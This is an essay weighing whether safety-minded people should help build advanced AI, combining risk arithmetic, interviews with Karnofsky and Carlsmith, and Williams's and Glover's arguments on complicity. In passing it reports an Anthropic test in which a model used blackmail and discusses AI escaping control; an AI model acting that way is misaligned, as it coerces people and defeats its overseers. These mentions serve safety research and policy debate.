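# Should good people take part in building AI? The argument and whether it holds under competition

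## The argument and what it assumes

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence believe that it could do enormous harm, perhaps even cause human extinction. They usually explain their choice by arguing that conscientious people should take part because, if they refuse, less careful people will build AI without them. This is the participation argument. Founders have used it to justify starting AI companies, and researchers have used it to justify joining them. Politicians and executives make a version of it about whole countries.

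Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic. In July 2025, he described to the podcast host Robert Wiblin a scenario in which everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stays away from AI companies and from any work that makes AI more capable. He expected development to slow a little. The remaining companies would take the investment and a lot of the talent, and carry on without the people who had been working there out of concern for safety. Karnofsky would welcome the slower pace for its own sake, but he thought the result would be worse on balance.

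He is not a neutral judge of this, as he said himself, because he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. He accepts that abstention (refusal to help, whether by one person or by everyone who shares the concern) gains some time, but disputes whether that time is worth the loss of careful people.

### Two statements of the argument

The argument predates the companies that now rely on it. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world, start-up-like pay for the staff, and support for all regulation. Musk replied the same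 evening that it was probably worth a conversation, and by the end of the year they had announced OpenAI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

In that suit, Musk's lawyers alleged in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) that Altman had only pretended to share Musk's worries in order to get his money and contacts. An opponent's court filing is weak evidence of what Altman felt, but the allegation illustrates a problem with the argument. A developer can make it without giving anything up, so a careless developer can use exactly the same words as a careful one.

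Anthropic makes its version of the argument in *Claude's Constitution*, a document released in January 2026 that describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith admit that the company's position is peculiar, since it develops AI while regarding it as potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have some safety-focused companies at the frontier than for those companies to "cede that ground" to others who care less about safety. (The frontier means the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that build them.) They also concede that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy.

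Both statements depend on a condition that neither passage gives much reason to accept. They also leave out most of the steps between "someone will do it" and "so we should".

### Five premises

With the missing steps put in, the argument needs these premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI anyway, whether or not careful people help.
2. Careful developers would build it more safely than the people who would otherwise do it.
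3. Careful developers can gain enough influence to matter.
4. Their joining adds less danger than it removes.
5. They stay careful under competition.

A careful developer, here, is one that would accept some loss of speed or profit to lower the risk of serious harm.

The conclusion depends on all five assumptions. If nobody would build advanced AI without careful people's help, then by helping they create the danger they hoped to reduce. If care has no effect on how safe the systems are, it doesn't matter who builds them. A careful developer changes very little if nobody copies or listens to it, and if it speeds up the whole field, it may do more harm than its good example can offset. A developer that starts careful and becomes careless is one more careless developer, with the talent and money that its reputation for care attracted.

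The premise that careful developers build more safely depends on how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out a range of possibilities. At the optimistic end, existing methods are nearly good enough to prevent catastrophe, and the company says the stakes of anything it does would then be much lower. At the pessimistic end, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and a careful developer can help by proving this and raising the alarm. The participation argument is strongest in between, where the problem is solvable but takes effort that a careless developer would skip.

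Anthropic argues in its essay that influence requires a place at the frontier because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. A group that studies small models may therefore be studying the wrong thing. The company acknowledged a "difficult trade-off", since research done for safety might hasten dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind everyone else's.

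A little arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Let *g* be the amount by which the risk of catastrophe would fall if careful developers did all the work in place of careless ones. Let *i* be the share of frontier development that the careful developers shape, either directly or because rivals copy them, and let *k* be the fraction of their care that survives competition. Let *s* be the risk that their entry adds, for instance by speeding everyone up. Then taking part lowers the overall risk only if

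*i* × *g* × *k* > *s*.

Say, with invented numbers, that the risk is 20% with careless developers and 10% with careful ones, so *g* is 10 percentage points. A careful company that shapes 30% of the frontier and keeps all its care removes 3 points of risk. If its entry adds 1 point, joining is clearly worthwhile. If only a third of its care survives, it removes 1 point and adds 1 point, and all the effort has come to nothing. Below a third it does net harm. (The claim that someone will build AI anyway is what allows *s* to be small. Without it, *s* would have to include the whole risk of a technology that would otherwise not exist.)

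Real risks won't multiply this neatly, but the formula makes it easy to see that the fifth premise is the weak point, because *i* and *k* are not independent. A developer has to compete to gain influence, and competing erodes its care. Suppose the company in the example keeps two thirds of its care and so removes 2 points of risk. If it then doubles its influence to 60% by competing harder, but keeps only a quarter of its original care, it removes 1.5 points. Any extra pressure it puts on its rivals would reduce its benefit further.

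Competition can make developers less careful even if their values don't change, because they have more to lose by being careful. A three-month delay for safety testing does little harm to a company whose nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is three weeks behind, the same delay loses the company its lead, and with it some of the influence it entered the field to gain. A careful developer will by definition accept some loss, but the argument requires it to keep accepting losses as they grow.

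People close to Anthropic describe both sides of this dilemma. Askell and Carlsmith call commercial success "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Karnofsky told Wiblin that some ways of reducing AI risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. He also said that a few years earlier he had been unsure whether any company could compete while putting safety first, and had thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and behaving like all the other players. He thinks it has avoided that choice so far, but said this may not last.

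Outside critics make the same criticism more strongly. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 essay, objected that the essay never discusses incentives. He wrote that founders, funders, employees and the organization itself would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that anyone who claims they'll resist owes the reader a long justification. Philipp Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, thinks that one half of the company's founding idea, that powerful AI will arrive regardless, is holding up. He doubts the other half, that competition on safety would lead rivals to improve their own, arguing that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic the more it threatens their revenue.

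The hoped-for solution is a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to adopt similar ones, so that competition would reward care instead of punishing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes this as the company's aim from the beginning. He also warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts back on safety because its rivals do or might. The fifth premise therefore depends partly on which race a careful company is in, and the company can't determine that alone.

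### A researcher, a company and a country

A researcher taking a job, a company entering the field and a country deciding whether to compete can all make the argument in the same words, but how much each premise matters differs among them.

For a researcher the main issue is replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work. If the company would otherwise hire someone equally skilled, the counterfactual difference (what happens if you act, compared with what would have happened otherwise) is only the gap between two people. This makes both the harm and the good of joining look small, but it's tempting to apply the discount only to the harm. A researcher who says "someone else would have made the model faster" should also ask whether someone else would have run the safety tests. Researchers have the advantage that they can usually leave without bringing anything else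 down. Karnofsky doesn't think that everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic. Part of his reason for joining was that, given his marriage, nobody would have seen him as independent at a nonprofit either.

A company that joins the field adds a competitor, along with whatever capital and talent it can attract, so the premise it most needs to defend is that joining adds less danger than it removes. Some critics think Anthropic's case fails on this premise; one such essay is titled *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. People who join a company because it is careful also need its argument to be sound, unless they plan to change the company from the inside.

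For a country the rival is another state. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In January 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he had argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Behind the urgency is a belief that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) spells out: the first to develop sufficiently advanced AI might be able to neutralize every other actor's defences, cheaply and at little risk to itself. There is a wartime precedent for reasoning like this. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) urges well-meaning developers not to hold back too much, and compares their dilemma to that of the scientists in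 the United States who worked on the atomic bomb knowing that Nazi Germany wanted one as well. (The paper denies that AI itself is comparable to the bomb.)

The argument changes in two ways when the competitors are countries. First, "careful" refers less to how well AI is tested than to how it is used, because the fear about an autocracy is mostly about what it would do with AI that works. A democracy could win that contest with a badly tested system. Second, a government can pass laws that bind every developer in its territory, so it has much less excuse than a company for treating AI development as beyond its control. Legislators don't always see it that way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal,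 who was in a position to propose a pause, said of the idea, "I don't think it's going to happen."

### If I abstain, and if everyone like me abstains

People on both sides of this debate confuse what happens if one person abstains with what happens if everyone like them abstains. Karnofsky uses the standard example of littering. One dropped wrapper makes almost no difference, but a park fills up with rubbish if everyone reasons that way. He agrees that in such cases people should judge an act by what would happen if everyone who thinks like them did it.

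He denies that AI is such a case. In a littering problem, everyone would prefer a clean park, but he thinks too many AI developers don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may not care. They would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to hire. His decision to leave the race would have little or no correlation with theirs.

This seems right about the developers he has in mind, but the collective question is about people who do share the concern, and many of them have worked near the centre of the field. Musk and Altman presented OpenAI as a safer alternative to Google. Anthropic says its founding team had earlier led the effort to train GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. If everyone who found AI frightening had stayed away from 2015 onwards, the frontier would have lost much more than a few conscientious employees,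 and progress might have slowed more than slightly. It is hard to say how much more, because Google would still have had DeepMind, which it bought in 2014.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. Each company can then be right that the others will go ahead without it, even though their shared belief is a large part of what makes this true. An individual who abstains can't change that, but a big enough group might.

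### Three answers

One answer is to accept all five premises, at least as a good bet, and take part by trying to be the careful developer the argument describes.

Another option is to refuse. Some people refuse because they think a premise is false, most often the one about staying careful. Others would refuse even if every premise were true, like the chemist in a well-known example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who is offered weapons work that a more eager colleague will take if he doesn't. They think that even if someone else will do the work, that doesn't settle whether they may do it.

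The remaining answer is to take part only under binding conditions, set in advance, that hold the developer to its purpose without relying on good intentions. The simplest is an exit condition, a circumstance stated beforehand in which the participant will stop or leave. Altman's proposal of a nonprofit was an early attempt at a structural condition. In his 2026 essay, Amodei proposes a more elaborate scheme for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would be legally difficult without government support. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian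 governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

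## The case for taking part

Two of the fullest defences of taking part come from Karnofsky and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who used to work at Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Both believe that AI could cause human extinction and would like the world to build it more slowly. Karnofsky is confident that Anthropic does more good than harm. Carlsmith, who went on to help write *Claude's Constitution*, agrees but is much less sure, and he is blunter about what could go wrong.

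### Do rivals want to slow down?

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the full transcript of his interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky says that the coordination problem explains "almost nothing" about the difficulty of AI risk. People who fear AI often describe the race to build it as this kind of problem, in which every developer would rather go slower but none can risk doing so alone. If they were right, Karnofsky would agree that a company that races is part of the problem.

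He thinks many developers would welcome a careful company's exit, and some may like the odds. He imagines someone who would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in exchange for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever. Such a person wouldn't slow down just because a competitor had. He said that if tigers are trying to kill you in the wilderness, you haven't broken faith with anyone by trying to kill them.

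Wiblin suggested that the situation might have been different in 2019 or 2021, when there were only two or three serious companies and their leaders were openly anxious. Karnofsky partly agreed. He said that if everyone who shared his worries had left the field ten years earlier, it would have slowed more, but still only moderately, because other people were close to noticing what AI could do. He also thinks the extra time would have been worth less then, since safety researchers had little idea how to use it. This last point also gives some support to abstaining today, because if a month of delay is worth more now than it was in 2015, so is the small delay that abstaining could still bring.

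Wiblin also asked whether the heads of rival companies might privately want to slow down. Karnofsky said he was fairly well placed to know what the big players were saying in private, and that this was not his understanding. He said he would be embarrassed if it turned out that everyone secretly wanted this, and astonished if Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China did.

Events have since contradicted part of this. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They said that companies and countries were under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow", the coordination problem that Karnofsky had dismissed. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and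 the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. Sloan (2026) quotes him in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards.

Then, in September, Altman and Musk both backed Amodei's call to slow down, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

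A company gives up little by endorsing a slowdown that everyone would join, and it might still speed up if a rival left the field. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration, and the four companies did not include the Chinese developers Karnofsky also had in mind. So the evidence weakens Karnofsky's account of what rivals want more than his prediction of what they would do if one careful company left the field.

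It also suggests a reason to stay at the frontier that he didn't stress in 2025. If most of the leading developers would slow down together, one of them can propose it and offer to slow down too, which a company that has already left can't do.

### Three routes to influence

Karnofsky described three main routes by which a competitive frontier company can improve safety.

He is most excited about taking a promising safety measure, working on it in-house until it is cheap, and then getting other companies to adopt it. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic developed to make it much harder to jailbreak a model (trick it into giving help that its developer wants it to refuse). He said that getting the filters to work at all took a good deal of effort, and that making them cheap and practical enough for other companies to adopt easily took more. He compares this with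 solar power, which needed subsidized research before it could compete with coal on its own merits. Being inside a company helps because an idea that sounds good may fail in many ways when tried on a real product, and people inside can find and fix the faults.

This route depends on keeping down what Karnofsky and Wiblin call the safety tax, the extra cost a company bears for being careful. A rival that cares only a little about safety may still adopt a measure that costs it almost nothing. Karnofsky saw something similar in farm animal welfare, where campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy shifted their focus from converting people to veganism to asking companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the pledge was cheap and the protests were bad publicity. He guesses that about half of the pledges have held, maybe more. He acknowledges that the campaign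 aimed only to improve conditions for the animals, not to make those conditions good.

That also limits the method for AI, because the measures that spread most easily are those that require the least sacrifice, while a careful developer makes the most difference where safety requires a lot of it. Some apparent successes are also ambiguous. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has spread across the industry, but as Karnofsky acknowledges, some people regard it as a commercial improvement rather than a safety measure.

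A careful company can also compete on responsibility. If its reputation helps it recruit, rivals come under pressure to look responsible too, and they may develop safety measures that the first company never thought of. Talent is Karnofsky's main example of this race to the top, and also his explanation of how a company can take on the safety tax and still keep up. He says many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to take it on, and a company with better people has some slack to use for safety. By the same logic, he would send eight or nine of every ten talented people who care a lot about safety to the most responsible company they can find, and the other one or two to companies that need them more.

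Wiblin's counterexample was Musk's company xAI. Its Grok model had recently started identifying as Hitler, the press had covered this widely, and the company was apparently still hiring. Karnofsky replied that xAI does take some safety measures, and that a world where the weaker companies take weak precautions is still much safer than one where nobody takes any. Another problem is that recruits can see a company's reputation more easily than its conduct, so competition for staff will reward whatever makes a company look responsible, which overlaps only partly with what makes its models safe.

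The remaining route is to publish evidence about one's own models, which can do good even if no rival changes anything. Karnofsky mentions Clio, a system Anthropic uses to study trends in how people use its models while preserving their privacy, and system cards, in which companies report how a model behaved in testing. Sometimes the evidence is meant to shock. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team on an exercise in which a model used blackmail. The team member told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to reach people who had never thought about the danger.

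Outside researchers can run many tests of this kind on publicly available models. But they can't see how millions of customers use a model, or study one that its developer hasn't released, so a frontier company can add to what they find. People may not believe the company, though. Karnofsky himself imagines that if Anthropic announced it was stopping because its AI was unsafe, the world might finally take the danger seriously, or it might laugh at the "hypesters" and keep racing.

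Karnofsky also gave his listeners reasons to discount what he said. Wiblin estimated that Karnofsky's family had a stake in Anthropic worth tens of millions of dollars, and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate" and said people shouldn't trust those who speak from inside a company and should think about their incentives. He said he has never cared much about money, but he doesn't expect anyone to believe him.

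He advised judging whether the arguments make sense, which works better for some of them than for others. Anyone can look at whether rival companies use a safety technique, but very few people can check what those companies' leaders say in private, and that part of his case fared worst in 2026.

### What a partial success is worth

None of these routes reaches every developer. Wiblin's biggest concern was that the least careful company at the frontier might decide the outcome, however well the others behaved. The most reckless company might be the first to build an AI that escapes control, and the other companies' models might be too weak to stop it. Someone planning a biological attack could try one model after another until they found one that would help. In a military race, a government might accept a badly tested system for fear of falling behind.

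Karnofsky replied that the people with most of the resources usually win. Criminals face fewer constraints than the police, yet most countries have tolerable law and order. He pictures a world in which the three most successful companies take decent precautions, a second group some way behind takes fewer, and a few irresponsible developers take none. Most of the AI in that world would be working to detect and block the rest. He says this could still go badly, but he sees no reason to expect it to. His argument depends on the careless companies being behind, and he says that if they aren't, "then we do have a problem". Biological weapons are the hardest case for his argument, because a small attacker may have a large advantage over the defence.

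The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and people who share his outlook think partial success is worth even less. As Karnofsky describes their view, a developer can do a great deal of good safety work without improving the odds at all until it reaches a threshold, because a very capable AI will either want exactly what people want or ruthlessly pursue something else. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand this view and failed. He points out that people have plenty of bad drives and still do useful work without trying to take over the world, so he expects that AI systems could be somewhat misaligned without being bent on power.

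Neither man claimed to have settled this question. But the value of a careful company depends on the answer, because such a company can realistically achieve only partial results.

### Carlsmith's more doubtful case

Carlsmith explained his decision in November 2025, between leaving Open Philanthropy and starting at Anthropic, where he would help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He first considered the objection that most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case a better one won't help much. He gave this some weight, but thought that even an obedient model could cause a catastrophe by following instructions whose consequences nobody had foreseen. He also thought he was especially well placed to do the work.

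He thinks Anthropic as a whole is net positive in expectation. A frontier company can set good norms for the industry, do safety research on the most capable models and share it, reveal alarming behaviour, and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He counts its contribution to racing, faster progress and risky releases against it. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic.

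He doesn't put much weight on that thought experiment, though. Doing it properly, he says, means imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and some of them might be doing valuable safety work elsewhere. He is "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company does more good than harm. He is also wary of any account of its benefits that relies on the company doing the right thing at great cost to its commercial success. This reservation is important, coming from someone on his side of the argument, because the fifth premise, that a developer stays careful under competition, is hardest to meet when care is very expensive.

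Carlsmith doesn't think his own decision depends entirely on whether Anthropic is good for the world. Anyone who joins an organization usually strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular person's work can have the opposite effect. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there. The argument for taking part can therefore hold for a researcher even if it fails for the company.

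He describes the danger more starkly than most critics do. He gives this technology a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and says that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it. He writes that everyone who works there should face that fact directly. He doesn't believe that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

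Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk either, given how little anyone knows about making superintelligence safe. For him, the only viable justification left is that someone else may build it anyway. He recognizes that people can easily abuse this argument, and gives the example of someone who says that others will build it regardless and wants to take part.

Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* shows that whether a country should race to build superintelligence can depend on what its rival does, even if the country's values stay the same. In its example, which uses illustrative numbers, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush whatever you do, your country should race, because building first lowers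 the risk by 10 points and gives you more say in the world that survives. But if the rival would hold back, your country should wait, because rushing raises the risk by 40 points, and a better position afterwards is very unlikely to be worth that.

Carlsmith adds that some developers may rush regardless, because they don't believe in the danger. He also warns that a country that assumes its rival will rush can help make that happen. His case is therefore more conditional than the rhetoric of his employer, Anthropic, sometimes is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". Carlsmith supports efforts to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely, and he accepts that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone. He would be glad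 if those efforts succeeded, even though he would no longer have a justification for building it.

### When taking part lowers the risk

Karnofsky and Carlsmith both weigh benefits against costs without putting numbers on them. The formula *i* × *g* × *k* > *s* does this roughly, but it lumps together two kinds of influence, building the most important system yourself and changing how rivals build theirs. To separate them, suppose that one developer turns out to be decisive, in the sense that the safety of its systems settles whether there is a catastrophe. Then let

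- *p* be the chance that the careful developer is the decisive one,
- *r_b* the risk of catastrophe if a typical developer is decisive,
- *r_g* the risk if the careful developer is decisive,
- *b* the amount by which the careful developer's example cuts its rivals' risk, and
- *a* the risk that its entry adds, for instance by speeding everyone up.

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is *r_b*. If it takes part, there is a chance *p* that the risk is *r_g* and a chance 1 − *p* that it is *r_b* − *b*, and *a* comes on top in either case. The total is then

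*p* *r_g* + (1 − *p*)(*r_b* − *b*) + *a*.

This is lower than *r_b* when

*p*(*r_b* − *r_g*) + (1 − *p*)*b* > *a*.

The left side is the benefit of taking part and the right side the downside. Suppose, with numbers invented to show the structure, that the risk is 20% with a typical developer and 12% with a careful one (*r_g*). The careful developer has a 25% chance of being decisive, and its example cuts its rivals' risk by 1 percentage point. It then removes 0.25 × 8 = 2 points of risk through its chance of being decisive and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 points through its example, or 2.75 points in all. If competition erodes its care until *r_g* is 18%, the reduction from its chance of being decisive falls to 0.5 points and the total to 1.25.

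| Case | *p* | *r_b* | *r_g* | *b* | Benefit, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer stays careful | 0.25 | 20% | 12% | 1 | 2.75 |
| Competition wears down its care | 0.25 | 20% | 18% | 1 | 1.25 |
| Its care is worn down, but it is sure to be decisive | 1 | 20% | 18% | 1 | 2.00 |
| It stays careful, but rivals respond by cutting corners | 0.25 | 20% | 12% | −1 | 1.25 |

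Suppose the developer's entry adds 2 points of risk. If it stays careful, taking part lowers the overall risk by 0.75 points. If it becomes less careful, taking part raises the risk by the same amount. A developer that has lost most of its care leaves the overall risk unchanged even if it is certain to be decisive, so it does less good than a careful developer with a one-in-four chance of being decisive.

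The disagreements about partial success fit into the same inequality. Karnofsky's points about cheap safety measures and competition for staff are mostly about raising *b*. His forecast that the field would slow only slightly without people like him is in effect a claim that *a* is small. If, as Wiblin fears, the least careful developer decides the outcome, then *p* is close to zero, since a careful developer won't be the least careful one, and only the 1 point from its example remains. On the threshold view that Karnofsky attributes to Yudkowsky, *r_g* is hardly lower than *r_b* and *b* is close to zero, so almost any added risk makes taking part a mistake.

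The calculation is different for an individual researcher. Someone who joins an existing company is responsible only for the speed they personally add, not for all of *a*. If their work lowers that company's *r_g* by 0.1 percentage points more than a replacement's would have, and *p* is 0.25, they reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points, or 1 in 4,000. That could outweigh the harm they do, even at a company that should never have entered the field. Carlsmith relies on this possibility when he separates his own choice from the company's record.

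If Anthropic sped up its rivals by joining the race, leaving would not undo that. So Karnofsky's prediction that the others would carry on without Anthropic is a better argument for keeping the company at the frontier in 2025 than for founding it in 2021.

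## The case for refusing even if someone else will do it

Every calculation so far rests on the assumption that people should do whatever minimizes the risk to the world. Some people who refuse to work on AI reject that assumption, and others think the calculations leave something out. Philosophers had much the same argument in the 1970s, using chemical weapons as the example.

### Williams's chemist

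Bernard Williams told the story of George in his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), which he wrote with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, and can't find a job. His wife works to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because that chemist's zeal alarms him.

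George's case is the participation argument applied to a single researcher, with most of the doubtful parts assumed to be true. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would say that George should obviously take the job, but Williams thought this answer was wrong.

Williams didn't reach that view by finding an overlooked harm. George might feel wretched in the job, but if taking it is right by utilitarian standards, a utilitarian must regard those feelings as irrational and can't consistently give them much weight. Williams also didn't worry that George would set a bad example, since George isn't a public enough figure.

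If only outcomes matter, George is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams called this negative responsibility and objected that it lets other people's aims decide what George must do. Because a keen rival wants the job, a man committed to abolishing these weapons would have to develop them. Williams thought it absurd to ask someone to set aside a commitment he has built his life around, as if it were one satisfaction among many, just because a calculation of outcomes favours it. He called this "an attack on his integrity", since it cuts a person off from the convictions behind his actions.

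Williams didn't think people should always refuse. He paired George's case with that of Jim, who wanders into a South American town on a botanical expedition and finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams supposed that Jim probably should. He didn't fully explain why the two cases differ, but he suggested it might matter that the people at risk are real and standing in front of Jim.

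If the people who fear extinction are right, the stakes in AI are far higher than Jim's. In other ways, an AI researcher's choice is more like George's. Jim knows how many lives he will save, and the people at risk want him to act. An AI researcher commits years of work to an uncertain reduction in risk, and nobody has asked most of the people who bear that risk what they want. Williams also conceded that his examples, especially George's, arbitrarily rule out other courses of action, whereas talented AI researchers usually have other jobs open to them.

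I think the integrity objection is a good reason for some people to refuse, but it applies to fewer people than it first seems to. Most people who make the participation argument don't oppose AI as such. They want it to go well, and some have built their lives around that aim, so integrity could just as easily lead them to join. The objection also has little force against a company, which has no convictions apart from those of the people in it.

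### Glover's reply

Jonathan Glover answered Williams in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation), which defended consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. He named the opposing idea after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person must not take part in lies, and that even if the lie comes to rule the world, it should not do so with that person's help. Glover objected that when taking part would reduce the harm, the person who refuses avoids personal involvement but leaves other people to suffer more.

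He also thought Williams had exaggerated the threat to integrity. People revise their moral feelings without ceasing to be themselves. Someone may be revolted by animal experiments, then consider what the experiments contribute to medicine and decide the revulsion was excessive. It also isn't always clear which feelings are moral. An atheist who went to church throughout childhood may feel the same guilt as a believer about lying in bed on a Sunday.

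If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see an admirable trait with too strong a hold on him. But if Jim explained that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and knew he should preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives, Glover would compare him to a wicked old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*. She is in a lake of fire, and her only good deed was once giving a beggar an onion. An angel holds out the onion to pull her to safety. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and it breaks.

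The joke works much better against Jim than against George, who could at most slow a laboratory somewhat. The integrity objection weakens as the benefit of taking part becomes larger and more certain, and for AI the benefit is uncertain even to people like Carlsmith who have chosen to take part. Utilitarians still think the objection needs an answer. Venkatesh defends utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* and addresses this objection first among three influential ones.

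### Small harms and replaceable people

People who say their work makes no difference may mean that their contribution is tiny, or that someone else would do the same thing. Glover treated these as separate excuses and thought the excuse about size was usually a bad one.

Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits return, now with moral qualms, and find a hundred beans in every bowl. Each bandit takes one bean from each bowl, because nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers again lose their whole lunch, but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in a line from Glover's original that Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) reproduces.

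Glover concluded that an unnoticeable harm still counts. Under his principle of divisibility, if a hundred acts like mine together do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. Each bandit in the second raid has therefore done a hundredth of the harm to each of a hundred villagers, which adds up to one lunch, the same as the week before. The principle covers only harms that come in degrees, so it doesn't apply to an election, where a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins.

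AI progress comes in degrees, so nobody can excuse their work on it by saying that they are only one of thousands. If a thousand researchers together make a dangerous system arrive a thousand days sooner, each is responsible for one of those days.

The bandit example doesn't answer the other excuse, that someone else will do it anyway. If another bandit is waiting to take the same beans whenever one drops out, a bandit who stays home saves the villagers nothing. Glover accepted that the excuse can be true in such cases, and he didn't think people could answer it by asking "what if everyone did that?" The philosopher David Lyons had argued that this question has to describe the act fully. Suppose a scientist is offered a job working on chemical weapons, and someone equally qualified will take it if she refuses. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, it would make no more difference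 than if one of them did, even though the result would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons. Leaving out facts about what others will do changes the answer but is dangerous, because a country that ignored how its rivals would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

Glover looked instead at side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which rival candidates may not be seeking. Refusing on principle may also slightly change how colleagues regard the field, whereas a disappointed applicant will only complain about the shortage of jobs. And someone who refuses can campaign against the work without seeming hypocritical. Someone who takes the job in order to do it slowly must constantly deceive others, and deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life. Finally, some small acts start spirals, as when each person who stops buying a currency weakens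 other people's confidence in it.

All of this applies to AI. How much an example matters depends on who sets it. Glover mentioned Bertrand Russell as someone whose refusal would count for a lot. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project, would be another. But a famous researcher who joins an AI company also sets an example, and may make the company look safer than it is.

Glover admitted that side effects don't always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take a weapons job. Anyone who weighs the risks of taking part should already have counted side effects, so these effects can't justify refusing if taking part is still better on balance.

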